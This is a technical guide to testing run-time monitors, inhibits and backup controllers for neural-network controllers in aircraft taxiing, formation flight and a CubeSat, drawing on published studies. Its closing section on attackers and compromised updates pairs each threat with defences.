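*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a neural network that flies an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. The researchers, from the Air Force Research Laboratory and several partner organisations, analysed a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash", but they had real aircraft in mind, including the Test Pilot School's X-62A.

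The network's commands go to a filter, which changes them if they would cause a collision or take the aircraft outside a permitted area. A switch then passes either the filtered commands or a safety pilot's commands to the aircraft. A separate envelope monitor operates the switch when the aircraft exceeds limits on quantities such as airspeed or angle of attack.

Hobbs and colleagues examined the signals between these parts one by one, and many of the dangers they found lie in the protective equipment:

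- The filter may send an unsafe command because the position data it receives are wrong, or because it sends a speed in feet per second to equipment that expects knots.
- Its calculation may take longer than the time available, so a correct command arrives too late.
- Someone may turn the filter off and turn it on again when the aircraft is already too close to the other one.
- The envelope monitor may tell the pilot that it is working when it is not.

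For a tester, the most useful finding is that the pilot's takeover command passes through the envelope monitor before reaching the switch. A single fault in that monitor could therefore disable both the automatic protection and the pilot's override. Hobbs and colleagues require the monitor to hand control to the pilot if it fails. A tester should check this by cutting the monitor's power, freezing its software and, in another run, making it continuously report that all is well. The last fault is the hardest to detect because the switch receives no sign that the monitor has failed.

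The analysis preceded any detailed design, and Hobbs and colleagues call the tables work in progress. The tables list no duration errors for the commands from the network, filter and switch, although duration is one of the four categories. These errors matter for the runway function because a steering correction that is right for one second will turn the aircraft past the centreline if it continues for three.

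Suppose designers add a monitor, a switch and a conventional backup controller to the runway system. A first analysis might look like this:

| | Network's steering correction | Monitor's inhibit command | Switch's transfer to the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when dangerous | It points towards the runway edge | It stops a correct network when the backup has no valid position | It selects a backup that has already failed |
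| Not given when needed | The filter has rejected the picture | Two networks share a wrong value and the monitor accepts it | The switch sticks on the network |
| Too early or too late | The correction belongs to an old picture | The aircraft is already beyond recovery | For a moment, neither controller steers |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The correction continues after the aircraft is straight | The monitor releases a network that is still faulty | The backup loses control before the aircraft is straight |

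The team turns each cell into one or more scenarios by adding a cause, a starting position and a deadline. Some cells have several causes, so the twelve cells could easily produce forty or fifty scenarios.

### Where the fault enters

A team can produce the same steering error by interfering at different points in the system. The choice determines which equipment the test exercises.

| Entry point | Example | What the test leaves out |
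|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A dirty lens, or a false scene in front of the camera | Very little, but the team can't dictate what error the network will make |
| Network input | Altered pixels in the processed picture | The camera and pre-processing. A real camera might never produce such a picture |
| Network output | A false distance or angle | Whether the network would ever make this error, and whether the input filter would have stopped its cause |
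| Monitor input | A false satellite position | Failures of the network, and errors that affect the network and monitor together |
| Command bus, after the switch | A false command to the steering | The network and the monitor's check of its output |

Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, in which the testers moved the stabiliser directly, are an example of the last row.

Switching to the backup controller will not help with a fault on the command bus if both controllers use the same bus. A test that injects such a fault can show whether the crew or the steering equipment copes with a corrupted command, but assessors can learn little about the monitor from a failure in that test.

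Teams can also make a monitor look better than it is by corrupting only the data that the network receives, which leaves the monitor with perfect data and a much easier task. In Have Leash, one position report goes to the network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the pilot's instruments. If the real fault would be in that report, the tester should corrupt it for all of them. The pilot then has only the view outside as an independent check.

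The network's output is usually the best place to inject the first faults when timing the inhibit, because the team can choose the exact size and moment of the error and repeat it. Hobbs and colleagues similarly planned to replace the network with a scripted controller in some tests of the filter, so the tests would not depend on the network misbehaving by chance. The team should then repeat some runs with the fault at the sensor, because only those runs include the camera, the pre-processing and the input filter.

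### What wrong output looks like

The shape of an error over time matters as much as its size, because a monitor may easily detect one type of error and miss another of the same size. For the runway function, five shapes cover many of the possibilities: stuck, biased, delayed, oscillating, and plausible but wrong.

A stuck output repeats one value. If that value is zero and the aircraft is straight on the centreline, nothing happens, and the team may conclude that the fault is harmless. The scenario should start with the aircraft pointing a few degrees off. The network then keeps outputting zero, which indicates no error, while the aircraft drifts to the side.

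A biased output is wrong by a constant amount. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, simulated a system that makes it possible to calculate the effect. It uses the same aircraft type, runway and picture processing as the General Electric example, with a similarly small network. A simple rule turns the network's two estimates into a rudder command:

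*r* = 0.015*d* + 0.008*θ*,

where *d* is the distance from the centreline in metres and *θ* is the heading angle in degrees. The aircraft settles on a straight course when *r* is zero. If the network's distance is wrong by 3 metres, the aircraft ends up 3 metres off centre. If its angle is wrong by 5 degrees, the aircraft ends up 0.008 × 5 ÷ 0.015, or about 2.7 metres, off centre. In both cases it travels smoothly and parallel to the centreline, so a monitor that looks for erratic movement would not respond.

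A biased network can still steer adequately. He and Schumann found that one of their two networks had a small bias on one side of the centreline, while the other made substantial errors further out on the opposite side. Both steered satisfactorily in the complete system because the controller tolerated the errors. The team should therefore compare the false output with the true value and also let the simulated aircraft respond to it.

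A delayed output reflects where the aircraft was, not where it is. At 30 m/s, a picture half a second old shows the runway from 15 metres further back. The controller keeps correcting errors that it has already corrected, so the aircraft may weave from side to side. Testers should delay the network alone in some runs and the network and monitor together in others, because a monitor that receives equally old data may match the network's output and miss the delay.

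An output that alternates between good and bad values can defeat any rule that waits for a fault to persist. One of He and Schumann's rules changes networks only after the picture has been unclear for ten seconds without a break, so it never applies if the picture clears briefly every nine seconds. The ten-cycle rule in the General Electric design has the same weakness, because one cycle of agreement after nine of disagreement would presumably restart the count.

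The hardest case is output that is plausible but wrong. Suppose the networks follow a line of old paint that runs beside the centreline and gradually diverges from it. Their estimates stay within the normal range, change smoothly and agree with one another. A monitor can detect the error only if it has information from another source, such as satellite navigation.

### Choosing combinations and searching for failures

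The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as a team combines faults with weather, speed and equipment. *Combinatorial testing* reduces it by covering every pair of settings instead of every full combination. With three conditions that each have two settings, there are eight combinations, but four runs are enough to include every pair:

| Run | Sun | Runway | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Dry | Clean |
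| 2 | Low | Wet | Dirty |
| 3 | High | Dry | Dirty |
| 4 | High | Wet | Clean |

Covering pairs saves many more runs when there are more conditions, but it can miss a failure that needs three settings at once. If the network fails only with a low sun, a wet runway and a clean lens, none of these four runs will show it. The team can instead cover every group of three, which takes more runs, or add particular combinations that the hazard analysis suggests.

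Combinatorial testing requires the team to divide continuous quantities, such as the starting angle, into a few settings. Software can instead search the whole range. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a team from Berkeley used software to search across six variables in a taxiing scenario, including the aircraft's starting position, its direction and the time of day. Boeing supplied the neural network but did not say which images the network had been trained on, so the team did not know in advance where the training data might have gaps.

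*Adaptive stress testing* searches for a sequence of disturbances over time. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe it as a search for the most likely path to a failure. Likelihood matters because almost any system will fail if the environment can do anything at all. In their example, an oncoming car can always swerve into another at the last moment. The method works as follows:

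1. The simulator starts from a chosen state.
2. A search program selects a disturbance, such as a gust or a change to a picture.
3. The simulator moves forward one step and reports whether the system has failed.
4. The program repeats this until the system fails or the run ends.
5. It scores the run, with a penalty for each unlikely disturbance and a very large one if no failure occurred.
6. It starts again, favouring the choices that led to better scores.

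If *p*(*a*) is the probability of disturbance *a*, the program looks for the disturbance sequence that leads to failure and has the largest product *p*(*a*₁) × *p*(*a*₂) × …. It treats the simulator as a black box, so the team does not need to understand the network inside.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They also developed a differential version that finds cases where a new system fails and an older one does not. Before installing a retrained model on any aircraft, a team could use this version to search for situations that the current model handles and the retrained one does not.

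Julian and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to their simulated taxiing aircraft, which moved at 5 m/s and took one picture a second. They first made 400 ordinary runs, in which the aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline and pointed up to 20 degrees away from it. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than 1.015 metres from the centreline.

The search then altered the pictures slightly. At each step, a verification tool called Marabou calculated how to shift the steering as far as possible without changing any pixel by more than a set amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. Julian and colleagues counted a failure when the aircraft was more than 10 metres off centre. These are some of the results from searches that chose between two disturbances at each step:

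| Largest pixel change | Result | Pictures before failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | No failure found | – | – |
| 0.028 | Failure | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.040 | Failure | 11 | −98.1 |

A controller that had succeeded in all 400 ordinary runs left the taxiway under disturbances that changed no pixel by more than 2.8% of the scale. A sequence of 11 larger disturbances had a log-likelihood closer to zero than a sequence of 26 smaller ones, which means it was more likely overall. A tester who looked only for the smallest harmful change would therefore have picked the less likely failure.

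These figures don't estimate how often the aircraft would leave a real taxiway, because the tool chose the most harmful pixel changes for each picture, while real dirt and worn paint appear by chance. The likelihoods also assume that disturbances in successive pictures are independent, although a real mark on the lens would persist from one picture to the next. The search found no failure at 0.027, but one may still exist.

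Julian and colleagues tested the network without a monitor. To test an inhibit, a team should run the search with the monitor, switch and backup connected, and count a failure when the aircraft crosses its safety limit before the backup recovers it. The team can then replay the most likely failures on real flight hardware.

### An illustrative scenario card

A scenario card records the whole test before anyone runs it. The team can't then adjust the pass criteria to fit the result.

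Published simulations offer several criteria for the runway task. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) uses limits of 5 metres and 5 degrees, based on the aircraft's size and taxiing speed. Julian and colleagues used 10 metres. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) requires the aircraft to stay on the runway and the controller to guide it towards the centre. The second requirement is useful because an aircraft can stay on the runway for the whole run while steadily approaching the edge.

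The card below is illustrative, and its numbers come from no approved test. It uses the 5-metre limit at 30 m/s, well above the taxiing speed in these studies, so a real team would have to derive a limit for its own aircraft and runway. The card assumes that:

- the flight management system follows two networks that agree, and the aircraft closely follows the false position
- the monitor compares the networks with an independent satellite and inertial position, and acts when they differ by more than 1.5 metres for 0.5 seconds
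- the switch takes 0.1 seconds, and the backup takes up to 1.5 seconds to stop any sideways movement

| | The control must act | The control must not act |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Incorrect steering during the landing roll | Loss of steering after an unnecessary inhibit |
| Start state | 30 m/s, on the centreline and parallel to it | The same |
| Injected event | At the network output, the position from the left and nose cameras drifts by 1 m every second, up to 8 m | A gust moves the aircraft 2 m sideways, and all three networks report it correctly. The monitor's own position jumps by 2 m for 0.3 s |
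| Concurrent conditions | Daylight, dry runway, 5-knot crosswind, monitor's computer at its highest approved load, no pilot input | The same |
| Expected action | The monitor inhibits the networks, and the backup steers until the aircraft stops | The networks keep control and return the aircraft to the centreline |
| Time limit | The backup has control within 3.5 s of the start of the drift | No inhibit before the aircraft stops |
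| Pass | The aircraft stays within 5 m of the centreline and is within 1 m and 1° of it after 10 s. The networks do not regain control | There is no inhibit or failure alert, and the aircraft is within 1 m and 1° of the centreline after 10 s |
| Fail | The aircraft misses any of these limits, or the backup takes control late | Any inhibit occurs, even if the backup then steers well |
| Void run | The start state was wrong, or the false position did not reach the flight management system. The team repeats the run and reports both | The start state was wrong, or the gust or position jump did not occur. The team repeats the run and reports both |
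| Data to record | True position and heading, pictures, all network outputs, monitor inputs and decisions, switch position, steering commands, alerts, computer load and installed versions, all timed by one clock | The same |

The aircraft is assumed to drift sideways at 1 m/s, and it may drift another 1.5 metres while the backup straightens it. The backup must therefore take over within 3.5 seconds, before the aircraft is 3.5 metres off centre. If everything works as designed, the difference reaches 1.5 metres after 1.5 seconds, the monitor confirms it at 2 seconds and the backup takes over at 2.1 seconds. The aircraft should then get no further than 3.6 metres from the centreline.

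The paired case prevents an oversensitive monitor from passing. A monitor that inhibited the networks at the slightest irregularity would do very well on the cases in the left-hand column, but it would fail those in the right-hand column by taking steering away from networks that were correctly handling a gust. Hobbs and colleagues recommend that designers set acceptable rates for both missed detections and false alarms, and a team needs both types of run to measure those rates.

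The team should then vary the drift speed. If the false position moves at *v* metres per second, the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline should be about 1.5 + 2.1*v* metres. The design should therefore keep the aircraft within the limit at drift speeds up to about 1.7 m/s and fail above that. Runs at 1.5 and 1.8 m/s would test this prediction. If the aircraft crosses the limit at 1.5 m/s, one of the assumed times is probably wrong, and the recorded times should show which.

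## Testing in degraded conditions

The scenario card for the runway function assumed daylight, a dry runway and accurate position data for the monitor. In service, a model is more likely to fail when something else has already gone wrong, such as a dirty lens or fog, and the same problem may also weaken the monitor or the backup controller. Testers therefore have to check whether the inhibit still works in conditions degraded by weather, wear or faults. Deliberate data corruption needs separate tests because an attacker can choose the worst moment.

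### What makes a degraded test representative

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of a two-year, EASA-managed research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. It uses two definitions from EASA's guidance. A data set is *complete* if it sufficiently covers the conditions in which the model has to operate, and *representative* if its key characteristics have much the same distribution as the inputs in actual use.

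It is hard to build a training data set that both reflects how often conditions occur in operation and contains enough examples of rare ones. If fog affects one landing in 500, a data set of 1,000 typical landings contains about two in fog, which is too few to learn from. The MLEAP Consortium considers a trade-off necessary, because developers have to include extra examples of rare cases for a model to handle them correctly.

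Test teams have the same problem, and they can deal with it by reporting each condition separately. Suppose a team runs 200 demands in clear air and 200 in fog, and the inhibit misses 1 in clear air and 20 in fog. The raw average miss rate is 5.25%. Weighting the results by how often fog occurs lowers it to 0.52%, assuming the network fails no more often in fog than in clear air. Neither average shows that the inhibit misses 10% of demands in fog.

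Tests should also go beyond the conditions approved for the model. The MLEAP report distinguishes the *operational domain*, the conditions in which the whole system has to work, from the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the model has to work correctly. The inhibit matters most inside the operational domain but outside the ODD, where the vehicle may still operate but the model wasn't designed to work. For example, fog may reduce visibility below the approved level during a landing roll, when the aircraft can't wait for it to clear.

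EASA's definitions concern data, but a representative set of tests for an inhibit should also cover combinations of conditions, because the inhibit may work under each condition alone and fail when they occur together. The scenario card from the runway example illustrates this with a monitor that acts when the network's position estimate differs from an independent one by 1.5 metres, and an aircraft that has to stay within 5 metres of the centreline.

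| Condition | Greatest distance from the centreline |
|---|---|
| As on the card, drifting at 1 m/s | 3.6 m |
| The independent position is wrong by 0.8 m, which hides part of the drift | 4.4 m |
| The runway is wet, so the backup needs 2.5 s to straighten the aircraft and not 1.5 s | 4.6 m |
| Both | 5.4 m |

The aircraft passes with either problem alone but fails with both. The numbers are illustrative, but a team could do the same calculation for its own vehicle to choose which combinations to test.

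The last requirement is to test the control without the resources it needs. An inhibit depends on electrical power, computing time, position data, a working switch and enough grip for the backup to steer. A rollback depends on other resources, including the radio link. A team that has practised the rollback only with a healthy link would not know how much longer it takes with a weak one. In the earlier satellite example, uploading a model took 104 minutes of contact. If a fault weakens the antenna and cuts the data rate to a tenth, the upload needs 105 ten-minute contacts, or nearly seven days at one contact per orbit.

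### Types of degradation and their common causes

| What degrades | Example | Possible effect on the inhibit |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Fog, low sun or a wet runway | The network's errors grow, and the backup needs longer to recover |
| Sensors | A dirty lens or a frozen satellite position | The monitor compares the network with a wrong reference |
| Computing | A restart, or another program that uses most of the processor | The monitor's decision arrives late |
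| Communications | A weak or delayed radio link | The operator's stop command arrives late or not at all |
| Crew | Fatigue, incapacitation or several alerts at once | Nobody notices that the model has failed |
| Backup controller | A failed thruster or a nearly empty battery | The switch works, but the recovery does not |

A realistic fault often creates several degraded conditions at once. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, for example, left out the extra alerts that the real sensor fault produced, so the pilots in the tests had an easier job than the airline crews who faced that fault.

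The most dangerous faults disable the model and its monitor together. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong output on one landing in 1,000, and its monitor fails to act on one such error in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide on one landing in a million. But if fog causes a tenth of the model's errors and always disables the monitor too, they coincide on at least one landing in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A team that tests the model in fog and the monitor in clear air would get good results from both tests and miss the problem.

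The monitor that He and Schumann built for runway tracking relies on the same camera as the network it checks to measure brightness, fuzziness and obstruction. Its rule against pointing towards the runway edge for too long uses the network's own estimates of position and heading, so the rule never applies if the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline. He and Schumann added data from a navigation system such as GPS, but they treat that data as unverified.

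An assessor can look for common causes of failure by listing what the model, monitor, switch and backup each need, down to the power supply and the clock. The assessor should then test what happens when anything that appears more than once fails. In the General Electric runway design, the three cameras have separate mountings and networks, but all photograph the same runway in the same light.

Some backups need very few resources. The STARS research by Hobbs and colleagues included a constraint for a satellite that inspects or docks with another one. If a fault or loss of power stops its thrusters, its natural motion must not cause a collision over an extended period. Testers can check this by cutting all thrust at many points along an approach and simulating the unpowered path from each. A conventional safe mode needs more, including working attitude control and radio, because it has to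 turn the solar panels towards the Sun and contact the ground.

Gradually increasing a degradation can show whether the parts fail in a safe order. Suppose the network becomes unsafe when visibility falls below 400 metres, but the monitor rejects its output only below 300. Between those two values, nothing inhibits the unsafe network. If the backup also relies on a camera and stops working below 350 metres, it will already have failed when the monitor rejects the network's output, so the inhibit gives no protection at any visibility below 400 metres. In He and Schumann's simulator, each run down the runway took about three minutes. At that rate, a team could test 20 levels of visibility five times each in about five hours.

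### A runway network in the dark

Paul and colleagues show how much a change of light can affect a network. Their results cover the network described earlier, which learned from simulator pictures in all four kinds of light, and four others that each learned from one kind. The figures below are the combined squared error in distance and heading, rounded to one decimal place.

| Training pictures | Afternoon test | Morning test | Overcast test | Night test |
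|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The loss of the network trained on afternoon pictures rose from 3.27 in the afternoon to 68.9 at night, about 21 times as high. A network trained on all four conditions did much better, and at night it outperformed the network trained only on night pictures. However, its loss at night was still more than four times as high as in any other condition.

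The training set contained about 45,000 night pictures, slightly more than for any other condition, so a shortage of them can't explain the difference. A developer who judged the set's completeness by counting pictures would have found nothing wrong.

The loss mixes metres and degrees, so it does not convert directly into a position on the runway. If the loss is a simple sum and all of it came from distance, the typical error of the all-conditions network would be about 4 metres at night and under 2 metres otherwise. If it all came from heading, the error at night would be about 4 degrees. The average also doesn't distinguish a network that is always slightly wrong from one that is occasionally very wrong, and a monitor might catch only one of these.

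These figures measure the networks' errors on individual pictures. They don't show whether an inhibit would work, because the tests included no monitor, backup controller or moving aircraft. They also don't cover combined conditions, such as a wet runway at night.

They do suggest what a test of the inhibit should look for. The input filter might reject night pictures for the afternoon network, but it would probably accept them for the all-conditions network, which learned from similar pictures. That network would then steer with about twice its usual error, and the filter would give no warning. Comparing the three cameras may not help either, since darkness affects all of them.

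The pre-processing shifts every picture to the same average brightness before the network receives it, so a monitor that measures average brightness after this step can't detect darkness. The monitor would have to measure brightness before the shift. A team could test the monitor by starting a landing roll with the runway lights on and then switching them off.

### Checking data and robustness

MLEAP's results help explain why a picture count is such a weak check. The researchers identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, including how developers collect and label the data. They tried a range of academic methods and commercial tools, but none of the tools isolated even some of these factors, and the results always needed expert interpretation. An applicant who presents a single completeness score should therefore have to explain what it measures and which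 conditions it could miss.

Even a complete data set does not guarantee a model that copes with poor inputs. EASA uses *robustness* for good performance on adverse inputs and *stability* for consistent performance on regular ones. The MLEAP team compared three ways to assess them:

- **Statistical methods** measure the model's performance on a large set of inputs. For a network that finds damage on aircraft, the team blurred the pictures, added noise and changed the brightness. These methods are fairly easy to set up, but no sample can cover every possible picture.
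- **Formal methods** prove that the output stays within limits for every input in a defined range. With current technology, most of these proofs are local. They may show that a small change to one picture won't alter the answer much, but leave most other pictures uncovered.
- **Empirical methods** include field trials, in which the model runs inside a system in a realistic environment. They are practical, but provide less confidence because the testers observe only how the whole system behaves. The team suggests considering them for functions of low criticality.

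The MLEAP Consortium recommends combining these three methods. Even together, they do not fully test an inhibit, because they assess the model and not the monitor. A network that tolerates blur well will need fewer interventions, but its monitor may still fail to act when the blur becomes too strong.

It also warns that a target such as 95% accuracy does not specify how the errors are spread, and this warning matters more to an inhibit. Suppose a landing roll lasts 20 seconds and the network processes ten pictures a second. An error rate of 5% means ten wrong answers. The controller may smooth them out if they occur one at a time, but ten in a row would give the aircraft a full second of wrong steering. Degraded conditions tend to produce errors in a row, because dirt stays on the lens and a shadow stays on the runway.

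The MLEAP process also requires developers to recheck performance after they install the model in its target environment, and to return to the design if performance drops substantially. Tests in degraded conditions should follow the same rule, because a monitor that responds quickly enough on a busy desktop computer may be too slow on a busy flight computer.

### A neural network in orbit

In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe how a neural network progressed from simulation to orbit. The Aerospace Corporation, a US space research organisation, led the work. The network ran on a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. It chose which directions the satellite should turn to, and the ordinary attitude control system carried out the turns. The network had to point a sensor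 within 30 degrees of a target direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

The team tested the network in stages:

1. They ran thousands of simulations with textbook equations of motion, including searches for combinations and sequences that would make the network fail.
2. They used a more detailed simulation of the actual satellite.
3. They ran ten *processor-in-the-loop* tests, in which the network ran on the spacecraft's processor and controlled a simulated satellite.
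4. They ran eight hardware-in-the-loop tests, which added a twin of the satellite's attitude control board to the loop.
5. They tested the network on the satellite in orbit.

At every stage, the network's commands changed the real or simulated satellite's motion, which changed the network's next input. Spacecraft testers often use recorded data instead. They can use a recording to check whether software runs on the flight processor and whether a monitor detects a fault, but not whether the backup then recovers the vehicle, because the recording stays the same whatever the software commands.

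The processor tests revealed both of the errors that Hobbs and colleagues describe. The network was sending new commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between turns, and the calculation of the commanded directions contained a mistake. The team corrected both before flight. Ten tests on the right equipment were valuable, despite being so few, because even thousands of simple simulations can't reveal an error in something they leave out.

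The network behaved much the same in orbit as it had on the ground. As the Sun approached the chosen direction, the network turned the sensor away and kept the required 45 degrees between the sensor's direction and the Sun. When the team reran the ground tests with the flight's starting conditions, the satellite's simulated attitude was usually within 5 degrees of the real one.

The team also evaluated a watchdog called BetterNet on the flight data. It reads the values inside the neural network and estimates whether the network will meet its requirements, whereas an ordinary watchdog timer restarts a frozen computer. Engineers first fit a statistical model that relates the network's internal values to performance in simulation. A separate outlier score indicates when the network is in a situation unlike the simulations, where the estimate may be unreliable.

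BetterNet's predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That would be ample time for an automatic inhibit, and perhaps enough for a ground operator in contact with the satellite. The outlier score stayed low, which suggests the simulations had covered this kind of situation.

The result is promising, but the satellite missed its pointing requirement because it was correctly avoiding the Sun. The sensor had to point within 30 degrees of the chosen direction and stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun, which is impossible once the Sun is within 15 degrees of that direction. Any backup controller would have the same difficulty. An inhibit that acted on BetterNet's prediction could therefore have made a false intervention by taking control from a network that was behaving correctly.

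Operators can also easily predict the Sun's approach well in advance. If the satellite orbits every 95 minutes, the Sun's direction relative to the orbit can change by about 22 degrees in 350 seconds. A better test of BetterNet would use a problem that operators can't predict from the orbit, such as a wheel that responds slowly. The team would also need to choose an alert threshold beforehand and count false alarms on uneventful passes. The team can't estimate the rate of missed or false interventions from one decline on a graph.

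Hobbs and colleagues had not yet injected faults in their hardware tests, though they say such a rig could include faulty sensors and actuators. They also leave their full results on run-time assurance, which they call safety guardrails, to later work. The study supports the claim that ground tests can predict this network's ordinary behaviour in orbit, but it does not show that anything would have stopped the network if it had failed, or that a backup would have worked with damaged equipment.

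The same hardware rig could provide some of that evidence by simulating a Sun sensor with a 20-degree error. The network could then keep the protected sensor 45 degrees from the Sun's measured position but only 25 degrees from its real one. A guardrail that uses the same reading would not intervene, and BetterNet might report good performance because the network's internal values look normal. Another run could slow one wheel just before the guardrail commands a turn away from the Sun. A team should also check the path to safe mode, because turning the solar panels towards the Sun could sweep the protected sensor across it.

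### Judging whether a simulator is credible

Most degraded conditions are too dangerous or too rare to stage in flight, so assessors have to decide how far to trust a simulator. They can start by checking whether it reproduces a normal flight when given that flight's actual starting conditions. Hobbs and colleagues used the actual starting conditions for a satellite, which let them separate errors in the simulation from differences in where the satellite began. They point out that nobody can know those conditions precisely before a flight, so ground tests are better at predicting trends and limits than an exact path.

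The assessor should compare the simulator's error with the safety margin. If a sensor must stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun, an error of 5 degrees matters little when the simulated sensor stays 60 degrees away. But if the simulated sensor comes within 47 degrees, the real one might break the limit. The CubeSat simulations were least accurate while the satellite settled after a large turn. A backup controller may command such a turn when it takes over, so a simulator that is accurate overall can be least accurate during the recovery.

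The simulated fault also needs to be compared with a real one. He and Schumann represented dirt on a lens as a black rectangle, which was a sensible way to find the vulnerable parts of the picture, but real dirt near a lens is out of focus and may let some light through. A team can put real dirt on a spare camera, photograph a runway and compare how the network and monitor respond to the real and simulated dirt. Comparing the pictures by eye is not enough, because visible differences may not affect the result and pictures that look similar may produce different errors.

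In their earlier account of STARS, Hobbs and colleagues wrote that no ground testbed for satellites is perfect. They said the biggest limitation of processor-only rigs is the lack of physics and realistic sensor data. Robotic arms and drones can reproduce a satellite's motion with real sensors and real disturbances, but they may exaggerate the disturbances. If 1 metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space, a positioning error of 1 centimetre represents an error of 10 metres.

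Changing the timescale can also distort a test of the inhibit. If one minute in the laboratory represents an hour in space, a half-second switching delay appears to last 30 seconds. The team should time the inhibit on a rig that runs at normal speed and use the scaled rig for other questions, such as whether the camera can follow its target.

A credible simulator should also reproduce known failures. If an aircraft once drifted off course in a crosswind, the team can enter the recorded conditions and see whether the simulated aircraft drifts too. If it doesn't, its success in stronger winds is weak evidence of how the real aircraft would behave.

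### A checklist for degraded tests

The following questions have a basis in published work:

- Do the tests cover all the conditions in which the model has to operate? This adapts the definition of completeness used in MLEAP.
- Does the team know how common each condition is in service, and can it justify the extra tests it gives to rare ones? This also follows MLEAP.
- Do the system's commands change what happens next in the test, as Hobbs and colleagues recommend?
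- Did the team compare the simulator with real behaviour from the same starting conditions, as they did after the CubeSat flight?
- Did the team repeat the checks after installing the model on the target equipment? The MLEAP Consortium includes this step in its process.
- Did the team keep its final test data separate from the data it used for development? Paul and colleagues require this for neural networks, because developers could otherwise fit a network to the test.

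The remaining questions are inferences from how an inhibit works, not published criteria:

- Does the degradation affect the model, monitor, backup and crew as it would in service, or only the model?
- Does the team remove each resource that the control depends on, especially those that the model and monitor share?
- Do the tests include combinations that use up the safety margin, even if each condition is harmless alone?
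- Does the model actually become unsafe in some runs, so that the inhibit has to act?
- Does the model remain safe in other degraded runs, so that the team can detect false interventions?
- Do the tests continue until the vehicle is safe, with the degradation still present during the recovery?
- Is the simulator's error smaller than the margin by which the vehicle passed?

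## Testing with attackers and compromised updates

Dirt, fog and worn parts cause failures at some rate, even if nobody knows it exactly. Engineers can combine that rate with how often the monitor misses the resulting error. They can't do the same for an attacker, who chooses when to act and which part to target. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, states that nobody had reported a successful cyberattack on avionics by July 2026. An applicant can't turn that record into a failure probability, because attackers adapt to what they find and aircraft now have more connections to other systems.

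### How an attacker differs from a fault

Suppose a monitor restarts once, at a random moment, during a two-hour flight and detects nothing for two seconds. The gap will overlap a 20-second landing roll on about 0.3% of flights. An attacker who can cause the restart can make it happen during every landing roll. A monitor may also miss only one in 1,000 of a model's random errors, but an attacker who finds an error it misses can use that error every time.

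An attacker can also target the data the monitor relies on. On the scenario card for the runway function, the aircraft drifts sideways at 1 m/s. If an attacker shifts the monitor's independent position to hide 0.7 m/s of this drift, the difference between the two positions grows at only 0.3 m/s. It reaches the monitor's 1.5-metre threshold after five seconds, when the aircraft is already at its 5-metre limit. The monitor needs another half second to confirm the fault, so the inhibit comes too late even though every part works as designed.

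*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves, for radio networks rather than aircraft, that run-time assurance can keep its safety guarantee under attack only if enough of the monitor's measurements remain trustworthy. For the runway function, the designer could include inertial sensors among the monitor's sources, since they measure the aircraft's own motion without a radio signal. Their position estimate drifts over a long flight, but a landing roll lasts well under a minute. A test team can corrupt the monitor's sources one at a time and then in pairs to find out how many corrupted sources the monitor can tolerate.

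Satellite navigation is an obvious data source for testers to corrupt first. A separate GAO report from September 2026, also titled *Aviation Cybersecurity*, found that the FAA had identified spoofing (sending false signals) and jamming as threats but had not completed the necessary risk assessments. It also found weak authentication in the applications that pilots and controllers use to exchange text messages. A remote operator's stop command would need better protection, because an attacker could block a real command or send a false one.

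Some attackers create conditions that keep a system from using its model, rather than trying to fool the model. *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), by the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group, describes this as *model bypassing*. The runway function could be vulnerable if an attacker made its input filters reject every picture. Testers should therefore try to provoke false interventions as well as missed ones, and check that the backup controller still steers safely.

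### From training data to installation

An attacker who compromises an update may not need to be near the vehicle. The same package can reach all three of an aircraft's networks and every aircraft in the fleet, so redundancy gives little protection. An update passes through six steps, and each needs different defences.

| Step | What an attacker could do | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Add or relabel examples so that the model learns a wrong response | Records of where each example came from, and test data from a separate source |
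| Training | Change the training program, its settings or the network it starts from | Restricted access, and a log of every change |
| Build | Replace the weights or the monitor's thresholds while engineers assemble the package | Two teams that build the package separately and compare the files |
| Signing | Steal the signing key, or get a bad package approved | A key that never leaves protected hardware, and approval by two people |
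| Distribution | Alter or replace the package on a server or in transit | A signature check on arrival |
| Loading | Use a maintenance computer to install the wrong package | A signature check by the vehicle itself, and an independent check of what it installed |

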